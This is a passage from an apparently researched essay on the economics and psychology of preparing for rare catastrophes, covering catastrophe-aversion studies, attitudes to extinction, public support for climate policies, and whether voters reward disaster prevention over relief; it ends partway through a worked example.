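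Lawsuits can fail to deter a company from taking a risk when the possible harm is far larger than the company's assets. Suppose a company with assets of $1 billion runs a laboratory that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $1 million. A $10 million safety system that halves the chance is worth $500 million to society but only $500,000 to the company, so the company will not buy it to avoid being sued.

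Wiener argues that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. This reverses the usual complaint about dangers that people have experienced vividly, which is that the public worries more than the experts. If he is right, advice about rare catastrophes starts without the public pressure that often helps get other safety measures adopted.

Wiener recommends precaution in advance, and he thinks the best reason for it is that societies cannot learn from a catastrophe by trial and error. Advocates of precaution generally appeal to uncertainty instead. But the effects of a new medicine are also uncertain, and doctors can try it on a few patients, watch for harm and withdraw it. One could reply that governments can learn from smaller versions of most catastrophes, such as the storm of 1989, which was a smaller version of the one in 1859. Kates's research on flood plains suggests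 that governments may then prepare only for disasters of the size they have seen.

Precautions can also be dangerous. Wiener warns against misplaced priorities and against measures that reduce one catastrophic risk by increasing another. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to limit warming, may be one such measure, since Rheinberger and Treich note that it could itself be catastrophic. The American swine flu vaccinations of 1976 were a precaution that did harm on a small scale.

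Even harmless precautions compete for money. The economists Martin and Pindyck show that judging catastrophes one at a time can lead to policies that are far from optimal, and that a society should not necessarily avert all of them. Suppose averting each of five catastrophes would cost 15% of national income, and each project looks worthwhile alone. Together they would cost 75%, which hardly anyone would accept. Wiener therefore wants careful analysis before precaution, though analysts will have no experience of these catastrophes to draw on, and that lack of experience is the reason for acting early.

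### Whether people are averse to catastrophes

*Catastrophe aversion* is a preference for the more even spread of deaths when the expected number is the same, as Rheinberger and Treich define it. Someone with this preference would find one accident with 100 deaths worse than 100 accidents with one death each. Rheinberger and Treich give the example of the American President and Vice President, who avoid flying together. If each flight has a 1% chance of crashing, there is a 1% chance that both die on a shared flight. On separate flights, the chance that both die falls to 0.01%, but the chance that exactly one dies rises from zero to 1.98%. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 either way.

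Putting two leaders on separate flights protects the government against losing both at once. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the opposite advice for a family of four choosing among four planes, one of them defective. He said they should fly together, because each person's risk is the same either way and hardly anyone would be left to grieve.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, took the question to a much larger scale by comparing three environmental problems:

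- a one in a million chance that 200 million people die
- a 50% chance that 400 people die
- the certainty that 200 people die

Each problem has an expected toll of 200 deaths. Sunstein would give priority to the first, because the harm to society from 200 million deaths would be far more than a million times the harm from 200, but he worried that in practice it might get the lowest priority.

The evidence mostly supports his worry. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people judged risks to the lives of others. Thirteen indicate catastrophe acceptance, a preference for risks in which deaths are more bunched together, three indicate catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. For example, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked 222 people about deaths on the London Underground. Only 20% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate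 accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked about a safety budget, 23% wanted to spend it on preventing the large accidents.

Fairness is another explanation besides numbing, and an experiment by Keller and Sarin provides direct evidence for it. They asked 53 people to distribute a scarce serum among 100 islanders who might catch a fatal disease. Giving everyone a low dose left each islander with a 10% risk of death, while treating only the northerners left northerners with a 5% risk and southerners with 15%. Both plans had 10 expected deaths, and 52 of the 53 people chose to treat everyone alike, although this made the number of deaths less predictable. Their answers about which plan was fairer almost perfectly matched their choices. People may therefore accept a wider spread of outcomes as a moral judgement, rather than by mistake, because they do not want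 to single anyone out for a higher risk.

Participants in one of Rheinberger's studies also said they would hold a planner accountable for many small accidents but regarded a rare large one as random. A minister who expected the public to judge accidents this way would have good reason to repair dangerous junctions first.

People's choices between risks depend on how the options are worded. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain result, but when they were described in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble. When Druckman (2001) mentioned both deaths and survivors, 43% chose the certain result.

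Rheinberger and Treich acknowledge that the choices were hypothetical, that few people are used to deciding for a whole society, and that most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 lives. Unlike a train crash that kills 30 people, a disaster that kills 200 million might stop hospitals and the government from working. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether people would give extra weight to the collapse of their society. They are evidence against assuming that the public already wants large accidents to receive more weight than their expected deaths would justify. Officials may differ somewhat from the public. In a Swedish survey, about 40% of public administrators preferred to prevent large traffic accidents and about 40% preferred to prevent small ones, whereas the general public preferred to prevent small ones.

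### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested how people compare human extinction with a catastrophe that humanity survives. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most ranked them in that order. These participants then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead.

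The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the difference between 80% of people dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between nobody dying and 80% dying. The second difference involves four times as many deaths, but only the first includes the loss of every future generation. Parfit expected most people to disagree with him. Among 213 British participants asked to compare the two differences, 23% shared his view, which the researchers describe as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Other participants answered altered versions of the question, and the researchers repeated the study in the United States.

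| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and any survivors' descendants enjoy a utopia | 77% | 67% |

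All the increases were statistically significant except the American result for sterility. The researchers conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to overlook the long term unless someone points it out. The reminder told participants that humanity could recover from the lesser catastrophe and go on to a long future. It roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. It may also have hinted at the answer the researchers were interested in, but about half of the British participants still did not give it.

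Among people already committed to reducing existential risk, 24 of the 28 who answered the basic question found extinction uniquely bad without a reminder. Experts who share this view may misjudge their audience if they argue mainly from the loss of future generations.

Calling the public's answer a bias assumes that Parfit was right. Some people may consider future generations and still think that preventing the deaths of billions matters more than ensuring that others are born. In a separate American survey, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral. The disagreement makes little difference to much of policy, because the risk of a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity is reason enough to monitor new pathogens. It matters more for refuges and other measures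 whose main benefit is that somebody survives.

### How far bias explains inaction

People express a good deal of concern about these dangers when researchers ask, both in polls on AI and in academic surveys, which suggests that they don't simply fail to grasp them. In the same survey of 183 Americans by Schubert and colleagues, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. On a 7-point scale, respondents averaged 6.01 for how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented. They averaged 5.43 on another 7-point scale for whether funding prevention is more important than funding areas such as education, health care and social security, where 4 meant equally important.

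Such answers require no sacrifice, and the question itself reminds people of the danger. Someone may sincerely give extinction a 6 in a survey and not think of it again for a year. Availability and the attention threshold could therefore explain why people rarely raise the subject themselves, but they are not evidence that people would oppose a measure someone else proposed. People can also be concerned about a danger and remain calm. The psychologist Matthew Billet told DW that people who believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse, and expect a utopia after it, can tolerate threats that distress others.

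Groups can also fail to prevent a disaster that every member understands. Milinski and colleagues (2008) put players in groups of six, gave each player €40, and let them contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it did not, they faced a 90% chance of losing everything. Players in a group where nobody contributed could expect to keep €4 each on average, while players who each contributed €2 a round would keep €20. Only five of ten groups reached the target. The stakes were small and the groups few, but the players knew the probability and size of the loss, so misperception explains little of their failure. Later experiments found that groups did much better when the players could communicate.

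People may even have a rational motive to disregard experts. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) models a group whose members each contribute to a common harm, such as pollution. They receive advice they cannot check from an expert who cares only about the welfare of the whole group. The expert wants each member to pollute less than is best for that member, and so has a reason to exaggerate the damage. The members know this and discount the warning. In the model, when the group is large or the damage is not severe, the advice conveys no information and members act on their prior beliefs. Because the model assumes that advice is unverifiable, verifiable evidence should weaken the effect.

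Decision-makers do take the risk of ruin seriously when they would be the ones ruined. *Double Whammy* (2013) cites an experiment in which 44% of managers switched to avoiding risk once a ruinous loss became possible. It also describes how six chemical firms in Philadelphia reassessed their risks after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India. The firms asked whether a rare event threatened the company's survival, whether dealing with it appealed to senior management, and whether they could afford an adequate response.

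Voters and legislators could in principle correct the mistakes of experts and agencies, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) argues that they are unlikely to. According to the paper, people without experience of catastrophic risks tend to play them down. Politicians who ignore an exotic risk are also very unlikely to face scrutiny for it later, so even a politician who judged the risk correctly would have little incentive to act on it.

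## Which measures people accept, and at what cost

People who want a danger reduced may still oppose the tax, ban or spending programme that would reduce it. The evidence is richest for climate change, because researchers have asked people in many countries about both the goal and the measures for reaching it.

*Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 40,680 people in 12 high-income and 8 middle-income countries between March 2021 and March 2022. Together, these countries produced 72% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2017. In every country, about three-quarters of respondents or more agreed that climate change is an important problem and that their country should take measures against it. Support for particular measures varied much more. The table shows the share of respondents who somewhat or strongly supported each of ten measures.

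| Measure | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for low-carbon technologies | 67% | 73% |
| Compulsory, subsidised insulation of buildings | 66% | 76% |
| Carbon tax that pays for environmental infrastructure | 63% | 75% |
| Ban on polluting cars in city centres | 60% | 71% |
| Green infrastructure programme | 58% | 78% |
| Carbon tax with cash transfers to the poorest | 54% | 73% |
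| Ban on combustion-engine cars | 43% | 64% |
| Carbon tax with equal cash transfers to everyone | 37% | 59% |
| Tax on fossil fuels of $45 per tonne of carbon dioxide | 36% | 48% |
| Tax that doubles the price of beef | 30% | 36% |

The middle-income samples overrepresent educated people and city dwellers, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. In the high-income column, support for a carbon tax depends heavily on how the revenue is used. It is 63% if the government spends the money on environmental infrastructure, but only 37% if it pays the money back in equal shares. The lower figure is almost the same as support for a fossil fuel tax with no stated use for the revenue, although equal payments would leave low-income households better off on average.

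### Three beliefs behind support

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared supporters and opponents of three measures: a carbon tax with cash transfers, a ban on combustion-engine cars and a green infrastructure programme. Respondents' country, income, education, politics, car use and other characteristics explained only 17% of the variation in support. Adding their beliefs about climate change and about the measures raised this to 70%.

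Whether people thought a measure would reduce emissions and pollution accounted for 24% of the variation in support. Whether they expected their own household to lose accounted for another 15%, and whether they expected low-income earners to lose, 8%. Worry about the consequences of climate change accounted for only about 4%, since most respondents were already worried.

In high-income countries, fewer than a fifth of people thought their household would gain financially from these measures. At most a quarter expected low-income earners to gain from the carbon tax or the infrastructure programme, while around 40% expected high-income earners to gain.

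These beliefs may be a result of opposing a tax as well as a cause, because someone who dislikes a tax may talk themselves into thinking that it doesn't work. To test this, the researchers ran another survey of 1,000 Americans and rewarded correct answers. The links between beliefs and support hardly changed. However, rewards can stop people from giving answers they know to be wrong, but have less effect on beliefs they have sincerely adopted to suit their politics.

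### What explanations changed

Experiments give better evidence that the beliefs matter. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to watch a short video about the effects of climate change in their country, a five-minute video about how the three measures work, both videos, or neither. The policy video included drawbacks, such as the higher price and shorter range of electric cars. It also explained that a carbon tax with equal payments leaves high-income earners with less money and low-income earners with more.

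The video about the measures raised support for the carbon tax in every country except Mexico. On average, support rose by 27% of its starting level. The share of people who thought low-income earners would gain from the tax rose from 30% to 47%. The video about the effects of climate change made people more willing to donate to a reforestation charity and to sign a petition, but it had little effect on their support for the three measures.

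Even a large relative increase can leave a measure short of a majority. The video about the measures had its biggest effect in Germany, where support for the carbon tax rose by 55%, from 27% to about 42%. The respondents also answered straight after watching, without hearing an opponent contradict the video.

Facts about a real scheme may persuade fewer people. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite research by Mildenberger and others in Canada and Switzerland, which both return carbon revenue to residents. Residents underestimated how much they received. Telling them the true amount barely changed support in Switzerland and reduced it in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. Mildenberger and his co-authors concluded that party loyalty largely shaped people's attitudes.

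The results may not carry over to less familiar dangers either. Most respondents already took climate change seriously, so more information about the danger could have little further effect. Information might have more effect when few people have considered the danger, such as an engineered pathogen.

### A tax and a subsidy with the same effect

Suppose an average household emits 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and the government wants to reduce this to 9. It could introduce a tax of $45 per tonne. At 9 tonnes, the average household would pay $405 a year, mostly at the petrol pump and on heating bills. If the government divided the revenue equally, every household would receive $405. A poorer household that emits 5 tonnes would pay $225 and so gain $180.

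The government could instead help people buy electric cars and heat pumps. Suppose a subsidy costing $90 per household achieves the same reduction and income tax pays for it. Most taxpayers would not notice the $90 among everything else the tax pays for. A household that can't afford a new car even with the subsidy would get nothing from it.

Subsidies for low-carbon technologies and the tax with equal payments could cost the country as a whole about the same, because both return most of the money to households. But drivers would be reminded of the tax whenever they filled up. In high-income countries, 67% of respondents supported the subsidies and 37% supported the tax. In the United States, 59% and 34% did. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues did not tell respondents that the two would reduce emissions equally, so part of the gap may come from a belief that subsidies work better.

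A carbon tax that funds infrastructure is nearly as popular as the subsidy, although drivers would pay just as much at the pump as under other versions of the tax. The visibility of the cost therefore cannot fully explain which measures people accept. When the researchers asked how to fund green infrastructure, respondents preferred taxes on the wealthiest and a carbon tax to more public debt, so they do not simply want to delay payment.

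Fairness also affects which measures people accept. In most of the European Union countries surveyed, the researchers compared support for a ban on combustion-engine cars with support for a penalty of €10,000 or €100,000 for buying one, and the ban was consistently more popular. The researchers suggest that people resent a rule that the rich can pay to escape.

A government that avoids visible costs may end up with a worse measure. In an earlier version of the paper, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) note that political obstacles to carbon pricing can lead to less efficient and sometimes regressive rules, such as fuel-efficiency standards for cars. Buyers pay for these standards in the price of the car, where the added cost is hard to distinguish from the rest of the price.

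### The Swiss vote on an energy tax

Economists generally consider a carbon price one of the most important ways to reduce emissions. In March 2015, about 92% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal from the small Green Liberal Party to replace value added tax with a tax on non-renewable energy.

According to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, Carattini and colleagues found that concerns about who would bear the cost and whether the tax would work were key to how people voted. In a survey experiment, Carattini and colleagues also found that support for a carbon tax with equal payments rose when they explained that it favours people on low incomes.

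Voters rejected the proposal partly because its design was drastic. It would have replaced value added tax, the federal government's largest source of revenue, with an energy tax that would have had to rise as people used less fuel. An economist who favoured carbon pricing could still have voted no, so the result does not show that nine in ten Swiss voters opposed every form of carbon tax. A measure can lose heavily, as this one did, when experts support its principle but its details worry people.

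In France, people opposed to carbon pricing protested in the streets as part of the Yellow Vest movement, which began in 2018. Douenne and Fabre found that people opposed carbon pricing because they misjudged how it would affect them and how well it would work.

### Impatience and doubt about delivery

Protection against catastrophes usually costs money now and brings benefits later, if at all. A common explanation for weak support is that voters are impatient. They may also doubt that the benefit will ever arrive. Let *B* be the promised benefit, *t* the number of years until it comes, *r* a person's yearly discount for impatience, and *s* the chance that the programme survives each year. The promise is then worth

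*V = B × s<sup>t</sup> / (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>*

Suppose someone does not discount the future but sees a 2% chance each year that politicians will divert the money. To this person, $1,000 is worth about $904 if it is due in 5 years and $446 if it is due in 40. Someone who trusts the government completely but discounts the future by 2% a year would value it almost the same, at $906 and $453. The two people would support and oppose the same measures, but a government could win over the first by making its promise more credible.

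Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, ran an experiment with Americans in 2008 to find out which explanation fits. They described a reform of Social Security, the public pension system, that would raise taxes and trim benefits modestly now to avoid much larger tax increases and cuts later. Some respondents read that the crisis would come in 5 years without the reform, others that it would come in 40. Their later summary, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), reported that support was nearly 20% higher when the crisis was 5 years away.

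The delay mattered only to people who had little trust in government. It also mattered less when Jacobs and Matthews told respondents that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping" and easy to carry out. They found little sign of impatience and concluded that people mostly doubted whether the government would follow through. In an early draft, *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), they reported that people were most biased towards the short term when prompted to think about their own immediate costs. A visible cost may therefore make people more likely to doubt promises of later benefits.

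The evidence for doubt is stronger than the evidence against impatience. Jacobs and Matthews could randomise the reassurance about bookkeeping but not how much people trusted the government, and trusting people may differ from others in many ways. They measured impatience indirectly, through characteristics such as age that tend to go with it. But according to *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys*, the standard direct questions tend to mix up attitudes to delay and to risk, and people may give the answer that sounds respectable. The role of trust may also vary by country, since a similar experiment in Finland found no clear difference in patience between people with high and low political trust.

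### Who runs the measure

If people doubt that they will get what they pay for, their support should depend on who handles the money. Jacobs and Matthews (2015) tested this in *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods*, using a proposal to raise the American petrol tax by a few cents per gallon to repair roads and bridges. Respondents read the same plan with different bodies in charge. Support was one-third higher under local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers than under Congress. Among conservatives, putting local governments in charge instead of Congress doubled support.

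Jacobs and Matthews also varied the budget rules. People were more willing to pay when the revenue went into a trust fund, a separate account that the government may spend only on a stated purpose. This was true for purposes as different as environmental protection and border control. Giving control of the budget to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure people.

That last result matters for advice on catastrophic risk because experts often want to protect preparedness from politics. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's most important recommendation, for instance, was to create an independent statutory body. Such a body may improve planning, but the American experiments give little reason to expect that its independence alone would make voters more willing to fund it. A dedicated fund looks more promising, though it prevents a government from moving money to a more urgent danger.

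Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that trust in government explained only 1.6% of the variation in support for climate measures, which appears to contradict this work. But their analysis accounted for whether people thought a measure would be effective. Someone who distrusts the government will probably expect its measures to fail, so distrust may have been counted as doubt about effectiveness.

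### Sooner benefits or more lives

In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people pairs of imaginary options whose features vary at random, and ask them to choose one. From thousands of these choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature changes the chance that people pick an option, averaged over all the other features. This lets them compare the importance of delay, cost and benefit without asking anyone to rank them.

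Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, used this method with 2,405 people in the United Kingdom. Each respondent made eight choices between policies for saving lives. A policy could cost £10 million to £500 million, save 500 to 100,000 lives, and concern healthcare, security, environmental protection or natural disasters. Half the respondents read how many years the benefits would take to arrive, and the other half read whether the benefits would arrive within, after or long after their own lifetimes.

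People preferred earlier benefits. Respondents aged 55 and over were 19 percentage points less likely to choose a policy if its benefits would arrive in 50 years instead of 10, and 32 points less likely if they would arrive in 100 years.

Contrary to expectation, Barnfield found little sign that support drops sharply when a policy's benefits come after the respondent's death. Support was 8 points lower when the benefits came shortly after the respondent's lifetime than when they came within it, and 14 points lower when they came long after it. Support seems to fall gradually as benefits are delayed, and not because people want to enjoy the benefits themselves.

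The number of lives saved affected people's choices much more than the delay did, and they preferred policies that saved more lives later to policies that saved fewer lives sooner. This is encouraging for preparedness spending, but the experiment left out much of what makes such spending unpopular. Respondents saw a total cost to the country instead of an increase in their own taxes. They also had no particular institution to distrust, and nobody told them that the disaster might never come.

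### What people say they would pay

Researchers typically measure willingness to pay for something like Shulman and Thornley's refuges by describing the programme and asking people whether they would vote for it at a stated cost. They vary the cost from person to person. If 70% accept $10 a year, 50% accept $50 and 20% accept $200, the median respondent is willing to pay about $50 a year.

These respondents can support a measure without having to pay for it. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues checked their own answers against behaviour by entering respondents in a lottery for $100 and asking in advance how much of the prize they would donate to the reforestation charity. People who expressed more support for climate measures were more likely to donate, which suggests that the survey answers tell us something about behaviour. But respondents had little money at stake. If one respondent in 1,000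 won, a promise to donate $50 would cost 5 cents on average. In high-income countries, 77% were willing to donate part of the prize, while only 35% said they were willing to cut their heating or cooling by a lot.

Many respondents also said they would be more willing to change their habits if others, especially the well-off, did too. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) reports that Americans underestimate how many of their fellow citizens support climate policies.

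The wording of a question can change a survey's result as much as a real difference in opinion would. When researchers ask about a "carbon tax" without saying where the money goes, respondents must guess, and the range from 37% to 63% shows how much their guesses could matter. The answer options also matter, because about a third of the respondents neither supported nor opposed a typical climate measure. Suppose 37% support a tax, 30% oppose it and 33% do neither. A newspaper could truthfully report that most people do not support the tax, or that 55% of those with an opinion do. In a referendum, the result would depend on whether and how the undecided third voted after hearing both campaigns.

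The amounts people say they would pay also respond too little to the size of the benefit, an effect called scope insensitivity. Suppose that 100 million households would each pay $50 a year to save 1,000 lives a year, and that a similar group would each pay $55 to save 10,000. The first group would be paying $5 million per life and the second $550,000. An agency could not draw a consistent value of a life from these answers for a cost-benefit analysis.

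Barnfield's respondents did take notice of the number of lives, probably in part because they saw two numbers side by side. Voters and legislators usually consider one measure at a time, without another to help them judge whether 10,000 lives saved is a lot for the money.

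## Whether voters reward prevention

Consider a governor who could build a flood barrier for a city where a ruinous flood has a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance of at least one such flood during a four-year term is

*1 − 0.98<sup>4</sup> ≈ 8%*

About 92% of governors who pay for such a barrier will therefore finish the term without a flood, so voters will have seen its cost but no benefit. Over 50 years the chance of a flood rises to about 64%, so the city will probably need the barrier, but most likely under a different governor.

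Suppose a tax to fund a flood barrier would lose a governor 1 percentage point of the vote, and keeping the city dry in a flood would win 5 points. If the chance of a flood is 8%, the average gain is only 0.4 points, so the barrier loses votes overall. To break even, the governor would have to win about 13 points when a flood came. Relief is a safer way for a politician to win votes, because the government pays for it only after a disaster, when the public is watching and the victims know who sent the money.

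This calculation assumes that voters give the governor no credit until there is a flood. But they could reward the governor on the day the barrier opens because they think building it was sensible. Political scientists disagree about whether voters do this.

### Relief and preparedness at the polls

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in each US county with the county's vote in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They used federal records to separate relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control works and earthquake planning. For each election, they added up the previous three years of spending and matched it with records of damage from storms, floods and other natural events.

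From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending rose from $5 per person before the 1988 election to $68 before the 2004 election, while preparedness spending, excluding grants to fire departments that mostly concerned terrorism, fell from $1.41 to $0.53.

Counties differ in many ways besides disaster spending, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time and removed the national swing at each election. In simplified form, their model is

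*vote share = a × relief + b × preparedness + c × damage + d × previous vote share + county effect + year effect*

The vote share is that of the president's party. Because a few counties received enormous sums, spending enters as a logarithm, ln(dollars per person + 1). Healy and Malhotra estimated *a* at 0.454. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person would thus gain the president's party

*0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77 percentage points*

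At that rate, one extra vote costs about $27,000 in relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending, *b*, was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero, so there was no evidence that voters, on average, reacted to it.

Healy and Malhotra then examined why voters rewarded relief spending but not preparedness spending. The form of the spending mattered, since voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Preparedness projects that began and ended within a single term still earned no votes, which suggests the problem was not that voters credited the wrong president. Voters also did not respond only to recent spending, since relief in the final year had about the same effect as relief over three years. Bigger preparedness projects did no better than small ones.

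Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic because they seem unwilling to pay before a disaster happens. But voters also give a president no credit for shared relief, such as clearing debris after a hurricane, which weakens this interpretation because neglect of the future would not explain it. Voters may instead reward payments to individuals and overlook public works, both before and after a disaster. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

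### Where the $15 comes from

To find out how much preparedness is worth, Healy and Malhotra related the damage in each county to preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. They estimated that 1% more spending led to about 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million. The damage avoided for each dollar is therefore

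*(0.01 × 0.105 × $47 billion) / (0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37*

This is the saving in one election cycle, but a levee lasts longer than that. Healy and Malhotra assumed an annual interest rate of 4% and that preparedness investments lose 6% of their value each year. Each cycle's saving is therefore worth about two-thirds of the previous one, and the savings total about $15.

The standard error of the estimate implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund. If agencies start with the most urgent work, as Healy and Malhotra expect, the next dollar will save less than the average. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a short policy brief, puts experts' estimates at $4 to $15. Preparedness would pay for itself even at the bottom of these ranges, so voters' indifference to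 it is expensive. Healy and Malhotra calculated that spending another $1 per person before the 2000 election, or $291 million in all, would have brought a net benefit of about $4 billion, if the extra money had worked as well as the average.

### Support in surveys and referendums

Healy and Malhotra studied votes rather than stated preferences. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. They defined prevention for respondents as spending in advance to prevent a future disaster. In 2021, 69% said the government should prioritise prevention over relief, and 20% said it should prioritise relief. Strong majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also favoured prevention.

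People tend to agree with proposals that sound sensible and cost nothing, so Gilens and his co-authors told respondents that more spending might require higher taxes. They also showed them nine reasons to put prevention first and ten reasons to put relief first, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with prioritising prevention averaged 0.80 among those who had seen only the reasons for it and 0.72 among those who had seen both sets. The corresponding figures for relief were 0.61 and 0.55. Before mentioning either idea, the researchers had asked respondents what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30% wrote about prevention and 33% about relief.

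Respondents then rated four imaginary governors seeking re-election. Two had raised spending, one on prevention and one on relief, and had "increased taxes and cut other government programs to pay for it". The other two had declined to raise spending, one on prevention and one on relief. Raising prevention spending brought a governor 3.3 times as much additional support as raising relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

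Gilens and colleagues searched a national database for state ballot measures from 1990 to 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. They found 12, and state legislatures had put 11 of them to voters at general elections. Voters approved nine of those 11 (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. One of the 12 was California's Proposition 1E of 2006, which raised $4.1 billion for flood control. In the last statewide poll, 59.6% of those with an opinion supported it, and it passed with 64.3%.

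With only 11 referendums, one more defeat would have lowered the approval rate to 73%, so the comparison shows that preparedness is about as popular as other measures legislatures put to voters. Legislatures probably prefer to hold referendums they expect to win. Some of the votes followed a disaster. In their ballot argument, supporters of Proposition 1E mentioned Hurricane Katrina, which had flooded New Orleans the year before. Several measures, including California's, raised the money by borrowing, so voters did not face an immediate tax increase.

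A referendum shows whether people want a levee, but not whether they will re-elect the person who proposed it. The only candidates in the study were the imaginary governors, although *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Georgia Tech's news report on the study, says Americans "act on their opinions by voting for candidates" who put prevention first.

Support for prevention also has limits. In the groups most sceptical of it, close to half wanted to spend more on prevention, while a larger share wanted to prioritise it over relief. Across the whole sample, support for more spending fell between 2021 and 2023, as Covid-19 receded, by 6.6 points for prevention and 3 points for relief. Respondents in 2023 still clearly preferred prevention to relief.

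Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the public and state legislators and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. Information about past losses was enough to motivate support for preparedness, which helps officials because past losses are much easier to establish than future ones. According to Gilens and his co-authors, respondents who had seen their state's spending and past damage wanted, on average, about six times as much spending on both preparedness and relief, which would leave the balance between them unchanged. The legislators said they were less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief, and some may underestimate how many voters want preparedness.

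### Experience and information

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and disaster relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino emphasise that this is significantly less than half, whereas Gilens and his co-authors interpret it as strong support. The second interpretation is more useful for judging whether public opinion prevents spending on preparedness, because the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness from 1985 to 2010, which left preparedness with a share of only about 3%.

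Bechtel and Mannino found that neither self-reported nor county-level exposure to natural disasters predicted how people divided the money. They asked respondents how disasters had affected their households over the past ten years, and they looked up injuries and economic damage in each respondent's county. The third of respondents with the most self-reported exposure gave preparedness only about $600,000 more than the third with the least, a difference well within the margin of error. Patience had a clearer effect, with the most patient third giving about $2 million more than the least patient third and being more willing to support a local dam. Jacobs and Matthews had found little sign that impatience explained opposition to their pension reform, so the two studies differ on this, although $2 million is a small share of the $100 million.

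A possible explanation is that people learn from a flood that floods happen, but not that a levee costs less than rebuilding. To test this, Bechtel and Mannino told a random third of respondents that more investment in preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group allocated $49.7 million to preparedness on average, compared with $44.4 million among those not told this. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly. The effect was modest even though respondents were told of a 93% saving, which is more than most officials could truthfully promise.

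In a second experiment, respondents considered a dam that would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million. The river floods once every ten years, so the dam would save $2 million a year on average. Bechtel and Mannino set its cost at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. The cheapest dam would pay for itself in about a year and the most expensive in about seven. Despite this sevenfold difference in price, average support fell only slightly, from 6.8 out of 10 for the cheapest dam to 6.3 for the most expensive.

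Even when a disaster makes people care about protection, the concern may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding, according to polls that Healy and Malhotra cite. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed, which probably exaggerates the drop.

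### Why voters may re-elect politicians who underspend

The explanations so far for weak electoral rewards rely on voters being ignorant or inattentive. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) construct a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational. These voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect these incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

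The model depends on politicians knowing their own motives when voters do not. A politician might propose a large flood project to protect the city or to enrich a friendly contractor, and voters may be unable to tell which. An invented example shows how this could lead to underspending. Say 70% of politicians are honest and 30% are corrupt. Honest incumbents propose a large project only when the city needs one, which is 30% of the time, while corrupt incumbents propose one 90% of the time. A voter who sees a large project can then calculate the chance that the incumbent is honest:

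*(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 44%*

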